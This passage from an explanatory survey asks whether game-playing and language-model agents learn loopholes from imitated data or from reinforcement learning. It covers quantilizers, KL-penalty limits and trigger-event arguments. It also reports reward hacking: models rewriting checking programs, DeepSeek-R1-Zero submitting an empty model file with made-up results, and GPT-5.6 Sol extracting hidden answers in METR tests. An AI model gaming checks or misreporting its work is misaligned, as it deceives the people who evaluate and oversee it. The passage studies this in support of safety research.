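The limit also depends on applying the quantilizer to whole sessions. Suppose an exploit takes three unusual moves in a row, and players make each one a tenth of the time, so 1 session in 1,000 includes all three. A quantilizer that ranks whole sessions with $q = 0.1$ uses the exploit at most 1% of the time. If it instead ranks the options at every move, and each exploit move ranks highest, it always completes the exploit. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* later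 extended the method to sequences of decisions and gave an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's real performance into the score it receives and a remainder that the score leaves out. A quantilizer has the best safety guarantee if the score might overstate performance by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. In the opposite case, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. The paper also shows that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of an imitation reward and another reward can do arbitrarily badly, since nothing stops it from doing what no demonstrator did. EA's CCPT agent has a reward of roughly this kind, and it learned to use an endless-jump glitch on purpose. Its makers wanted this behavior for finding bugs, but it would be a poor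 basis for predicting what players do.

The guarantees assume that the developers know the base policy exactly. If they have 500 recordings and one includes the wall, the top tenth is 50 recordings, and an agent that matches those uses the wall 2% of the time instead of 1%. In one of Carey's tests, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. Across the tests, quantilizers served the designer's real aim better than optimizers but beat plain imitation in only one of three tasks.

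### Small errors that accumulate

An imitator can also fail, even though it has no reward to maximize. The calculations above assume it is accurate in every situation, but a real imitator makes small errors, and in a game each error affects what it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of play.

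Say an agent departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets. A session has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\hat\pi)$ is the agent's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's, then:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the agent can make its first error at any of $T$ steps. The other appears because an error may take the agent somewhere that no demonstrator went. Its accuracy in familiar situations doesn't guarantee accuracy there, so it may keep making errors for the rest of the session.

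An agent that makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong will make at least one error in 45% of one-minute sessions. If it always recovers immediately, it is off course for an average of 0.6 of the 600 steps. If it never recovers, the average is about 150 steps, rising to about 500 of the 1,200 steps in a two-minute session. Most games fall between these two cases, because players can often recover from a mistake.

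In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because the demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. More demonstrations didn't help, since the planner never got stuck in those either. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, more laps by a human expert likewise didn't reduce how often the imitator fell off the track.

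DAgger, which EA's researchers later used with designers, solved both problems by adding recoveries to the training data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

An imitation agent that strays off course may well run into bugs that its demonstrators missed. In the invented level, it might veer off the corridor and go through the faulty wall. But nothing in its objective makes it go back, so if its errors take it through the wall in 1 run out of 50, that rate stays the same no matter how many points the shortcut earns. A reward-maximizing agent would learn to repeat the shortcut. The imitation agent's errors also don't depend on where the bugs are, so it may spend most of its time off course pushing against a solid rock.

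Another drawback of relying on such accidents is that better training removes them. An agent trained with DAgger to stay in the corridor imitates its demonstrators more closely and is less likely to hit the wall. A studio that wants its agent to blunder can instead add random actions, as Celemin did in his level with a ghost wall, and control how often they happen.

### Close to the imitator but far from the player

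A KL penalty guarantees that an agent won't do anything its base policy gives zero probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this guarantee is much less reassuring when the base policy is a learned imitator instead of the person it imitates.

Suppose now that no player of the invented level would ever go through the wall, but a cloned network still gives the wall a probability of 1 in 10,000. By the usual standard, this is an excellent imitation, because so small an error adds almost nothing to the behavioral cloning loss. Training the agent for reward with $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the agent uses the wall in 69% of runs. Its divergence is only about 5.7 from the network but infinite from the players.

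Cohen and colleagues give reasons to expect such openings in any careful imitator, and to expect a capable optimizer to use them:

1. In a new situation, an imitator doesn't know what the person would do. It has to give some probability to actions that the person would in fact never take.
2. An optimizer can pick out the most rewarding of these actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that earn close to the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever scores highest."
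4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations of its data will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

The proof uses an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It includes every computer program that could predict the person's actions, gives each program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and updates the weights with Bayes' rule as more data arrives.

An added instruction can make any program that predicts the person well start maximizing reward after a certain event. In a game, the event might be the first time anyone owns a million coins. If this has never happened in the recordings, the original and altered programs fit them equally well, and the altered one has less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.

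An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most $20 \log 2$, or about 14. This total doesn't grow with the length of play, because once the agent starts doing this, the imitator assigns a high probability to the same behavior continuing.

More recordings help surprisingly little. They make it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet; for example, someone may already have owned a million coins. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, as recordings are added, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

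The proof depends on strong assumptions. No real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and an ordinary network may rule out strange behavior more or less firmly than the ideal imitator would. The agent must also encounter a suitable new event and be able to find a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The result is a problem only if the designers don't want the reward maximized, and a studio hunting for exploits often does.

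Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in written conversations and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with an empty reply counting as neutral. They first tried a fixed penalty, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy. They then capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 per conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, and later ones added little.

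With a cap of 10, the agent fell silent less consistently. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. They concede that the experiment doesn't test whether high-reward policies are usually simple, and that their systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

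In playtesting, this problem affects forecasts more than bug reports. A hole in a wall is a fault whichever agent walks through it. But if a hybrid agent often uses the hole, the agent's small divergence from a cloned network is not good evidence that players would use the hole too. The studio would need to look for the behavior in the recordings or watch new players in the level.

Cohen and colleagues don't fault the KL divergence itself, and they show that total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Limiting that distance to 5 percentage points would let an agent use the wall in 5% of runs even if its base policy never did.

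One recommended alternative is to change the imitator, using a pessimistic version from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis is that players never walk through walls, walking through a wall gets a probability of zero, and no reward can raise it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent stops and asks a person what to do. As long as the set includes the correct hypothesis, which it does with high probability, the agent's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

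An imitator that stops whenever it can't tell what a player would do would show a studio more reliably how players behave, but it would need a person on hand and would miss any bug beyond the point where it stopped. When the paper was written, nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator.

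## Experiments on where loophole-seeking comes from

If loophole-seeking comes from optimization, agents should find loopholes that nobody has shown them. If it comes from the recorded play they imitate, removing a loophole from the recordings should also remove it from the agents' play. Each prediction has held in some experiments and failed in others. The most informative experiments change only the recordings or only the reward.

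### A sensor that stayed on

Three people at DeepMind recorded 100 demonstrations of a task in a simulated 3D world. The player has to reach an apple behind a door, which stays open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The player is supposed to stack two blocks so that one rests against the sensor, and all the demonstrators did this.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, trained several agents on this task and seven others. One learned only by behavioral cloning from the recordings, and another learned only by RL, without the recordings. A third, called R2D3, learned by RL from a mixture of the recordings and its own experience. The cloned agent failed at all eight tasks, and the agent without recordings never earned a positive reward in any of them, even after billions of steps. R2D3 learned six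 tasks, including the one with the sensor, where it used a bug in the researchers' program instead of stacking the blocks. When it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed on after the block was no longer touching it.

R2D3 can't have copied this trick, because no demonstrator used it. But RL failed without the recordings. The researchers studied how the recordings helped in another task, where the agent has to push the right block onto a sensor in the floor. After 5 billion steps, neither R2D3 nor the RL agent without recordings could solve it reliably. The agent without recordings wandered at random and rarely moved a block, while R2D3 spent much more time in the useful parts of the room and pushed blocks more often. In the task with the bug, the recordings probably led the agent to handle blocks near the sensor, and RL then reinforced whatever opened the door.

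R2D3 also wasn't rewarded for resembling the demonstrators. It used their recordings as extra experience for estimating how much reward each action brings, and it learned best when the recordings made up only a small share of its training data. An agent that also lost reward for departing from the recordings might have stacked the blocks. The experiment can't show whether an agent trained with RL alone would have found the bug if it had ever reached the apple.

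### One recording of *Montezuma's Revenge*

Salimans and Chen (2018) gave human play an even smaller role in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player collects keys and diamonds in a series of chambers full of traps. Random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, so an RL agent has almost nothing to learn from at first. The researchers recorded a single playthrough of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes.

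At first, the agent started each practice game near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to match the score the demonstrator earned from that point on. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched that score, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. This continued until the agent could play the game from the beginning.

A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose a player must make $N$ correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake means starting over. An agent that chooses at random needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to earn its first reward, or about a million when $N = 20$. If the agent starts one choice from the end, it learns the last choice almost immediately, and its starting point can then move back one choice at a time. The total number of steps then grows with $N^2$, which is 400 when $N = 20$. Salimans and Chen confirmed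 this difference in a small artificial task.

The demonstration supplied places to start and a score to match. The program left the recorded actions out of the data it used to update the policy, so the agent learned its actions through optimization, not imitation. The finished agent mostly followed the demonstrator's route but scored 74,500 by picking up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after enough time, which let it continue differently from the recording. The researchers had not known that the key comes back.

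It is unclear whether this was a loophole. In their paper, Salimans and Chen call the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". A page accompanying a copy of their code, *atari reset*, instead describes the agent as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The agent's training would have been the same either way, because the score doesn't depend on what the game's designers intended.

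The result is also hard to generalize from. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not measure how consistently the method works. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) adds that some runs failed to learn the game and the method worked much less well on some other Atari games. Salimans and Chen compared their agent with published scores, not with an imitation agent trained on the same recording.

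Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) compared pure imitation with a combination of imitation and RL on 42 Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. The combined agent had a higher average score than pure imitation in 39 games, and in 14 it beat the best human recording it had learned from. These scores don't show how often the agent used loopholes, because a higher score may reflect better timing. To measure loophole use, researchers have to record how an agent earned its points.

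### Hide-and-seek without human data

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had no human play to learn from. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

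At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy.

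But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the program let them do so even when they were not standing on the ground. A seeker could therefore grab the box beneath it and move the box along with itself. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

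These agents found other flaws. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, hiders used the simulated physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally ran away with a box forever. That last flaw was in the reward, and the researchers fixed it by deducting 10 points from agents that went too far. OpenAI writes that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics.

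So an agent can learn to use loopholes without imitating anyone. But the agents needed an enormous amount of practice, and they may also have needed their opponents. While the ramps were free, a seeker gained little by riding a box, because it could use a ramp to climb into the shelter. Once the hiders had locked the ramps, riding a box gained it much more. In the formula for an agent held close to a base policy, the hiders had increased $G$, the extra reward for using the loophole. EA's RAID method does something similar when it stops rewarding ways to score that earlier hockey agents have found.

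### Cheating examples in a language model's training data

Language models can't start from nothing in this way. They first learn to imitate huge amounts of text, and developers often then train them to imitate a smaller set of worked examples before starting RL. But researchers can run a controlled experiment by choosing which examples the model sees before RL.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle to study loophole-seeking. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 29, for example, it could answer $3 \times 8 + 5$. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains a program that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle, it can change the target to 16 and answer $3 + 5 + 8$, or rewrite the checking program to accept any answer.

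The model earned most of its reward for passing the check and a small part for correct formatting. The researchers separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle, and counted it as cheating if it passed the check without solving the puzzle. This gave them an exact measure of loophole use, which most of the game experiments lack.

The researchers first trained eight models by RL alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. All of these solutions had passed the check, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 190 of them (1.2%) showed cheating. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the most affected models.

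| Examples imitated before RL | Cheating after RL |
|---|---|
| None | The model did not learn to cheat |
| All 15,599 solutions, including the 1.2% that cheat | 96% |
| The same solutions with the cheating ones removed | Close to 0% |

The reward was the same in all three cases, so the examples made the difference. But the examples alone did not make the model cheat, because it hardly ever cheated before RL began. The researchers also kept the cheating examples and reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Each reduction brought cheating below 20%. For this model, changing either the examples or the reward was enough to prevent most of the cheating.

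The smallest penalty had a surprising effect. With a reward of 0.75 for cheating and 0 for failing, a perfect optimizer would still cheat on any puzzle it had less than a 75% chance of solving, but the model evidently didn't optimize perfectly.

A few bad examples can have such a large effect because RL can only reinforce what a model tries. If a model makes 100,000 attempts during training and cheats in 1 out of 1,000, RL has about 100 chances to reward cheating. If it would cheat only once in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never cheats during training. In a game, one recording of a player going through a faulty wall may barely change how often a cloned agent does it, but can give later RL a behavior to reinforce.

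Exploits could also get into a studio's training data in much the same way as o4-mini's cheating got into the data. If a studio trains an agent on its highest-scoring recordings, it may select the sessions in which players used an exploit.

### What else affects the result

The effect of the examples varied by model. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the examples that included cheating. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, cheated less than 20% of the time. But when Khalifa and colleagues gave Llama 3.2-3B only 2,000 examples, 5% of which showed cheating, it cheated about 80% of the time. That set contained 100 cheating examples, about half as many as the large one. The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number, although the amount of training on each set also differed.

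The examples may also determine which loophole a model uses. After imitation and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost only by rewriting the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat through RL alone, cheated only by changing the target. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason. But if the same is true of games, an agent that starts from speedrunners' recordings might perfect their trick and overlook an easier one.

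Some of the tendency to cheat carried over to other problems. On a standard set of programming tasks, the share of apparently successful solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after imitation and RL. Here the model copied expected answers from the tests into its code, which it had not done in the number puzzle. Another language model identified these cases, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges.

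Khalifa and colleagues worked with small models and one simple task, in which cheating takes a single step and is easy to see. Their results don't show how often the same thing happens in larger models or in long tasks.

### When RL finds the loophole itself

The two models that learned to cheat through RL alone show that a model can learn a particular trick without imitating examples of it. But they had already imitated a great deal of text and code, some of which may have included similar shortcuts, so their cheating is weaker evidence than the hide-and-seek agents' box riding that optimization alone can produce loophole-seeking.

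Other experiments with language models point to RL. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model discovered during RL how to exploit the program that graded its code, and did so in 49.8% of cases. The researchers suspect that their method of discouraging this behavior works by giving the model fewer chances to try it and RL fewer chances to reinforce it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) concludes that the training signal can directly cause models to take shortcuts. The shortcuts were more common when tasks were more complex and when models used more computation to answer.

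Giving a model a good character before RL may not prevent loophole-seeking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of one model to follow different rules or values, then trained them by RL on coding tasks with loopholes. The models still learned to exploit the loopholes. The filtering in the number puzzle, by contrast, changed only whether the examples showed the exploit. Removing examples of a specific trick may therefore work better than teaching a general attitude, but no experiment has compared the two on the same task.

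Some RL experiments can't show whether a model would find a loophole on its own, because its instructions already describe one. In the training for *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the model's default instructions describe two loopholes and include a worked example of code that ends the program before any tests can fail. If the model uses this trick more often as training continues, RL has strengthened the behavior, but the model didn't have to discover it.

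*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two large models from DeepSeek that share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by RL. On tasks such as searching logs and processing data, V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty one along with made-up results.

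This supports the case for optimization, but Thaman warns that it doesn't test a single change, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. RL doesn't always lead to the same result. One of the 13 models he tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, exploited none of the standard tasks. Simple repairs to the tasks, such as removing access to files that contained the answers, cut the rate of exploitation by 88% without reducing the models' success. A studio can similarly repair the wall, which works whether an agent learned to go through it from players or from RL.

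### Counting loopholes as failure or success

A June 2026 measurement shows how much loopholes can affect an agent's apparent ability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how METR counts attempts that involve cheating.

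| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

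These numbers measure the size of the effect but not its source, because METR tested a finished model and did not compare versions trained to imitate different examples or given different amounts of RL. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

A studio faces the same choice when an agent finishes a level by walking through a wall. That run is a success for a tester looking for exploits, but it shouldn't count as one in a forecast of the level's pass rate unless players are likely to walk through the wall too.

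### What playtesting can add

Games are well suited to separating imitation from optimization. Researchers can plant a loophole in a level, know which recordings use it, and train one agent with no human data. They can also choose whether the other agents imitate ordinary players, testers or speedrunners. If an agent trained on testers' play, like those in the grid games, finds a loophole, a studio can't attribute the discovery to optimization without checking what the testers did.

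EA's CCPT experiment varied how much imitation counted, but not whose play the agent imitated. A stricter experiment would collect recordings from ordinary players, testers and speedrunners, and make a copy of each set without the sessions that use the planted hole. Researchers would then clone an agent from each of the six sets and train all the agents on the same reward. If only the agents cloned from unfiltered recordings used the hole, imitation would be the more likely source. If all six used it about equally often, optimization would be the source. A mixed result, like the one in the number puzzle, would show how much each contributes.

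Playtesting is less useful for studying whether an agent will break a rule it has been given. An RL agent in a test level usually has no instructions, so walking through a wall doesn't violate any. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, sometimes used strategies that its tasks had ruled out. A studio could study this by telling an agent that takes written instructions, such as the one at Riot Games, to report any hole it finds but not go through it.
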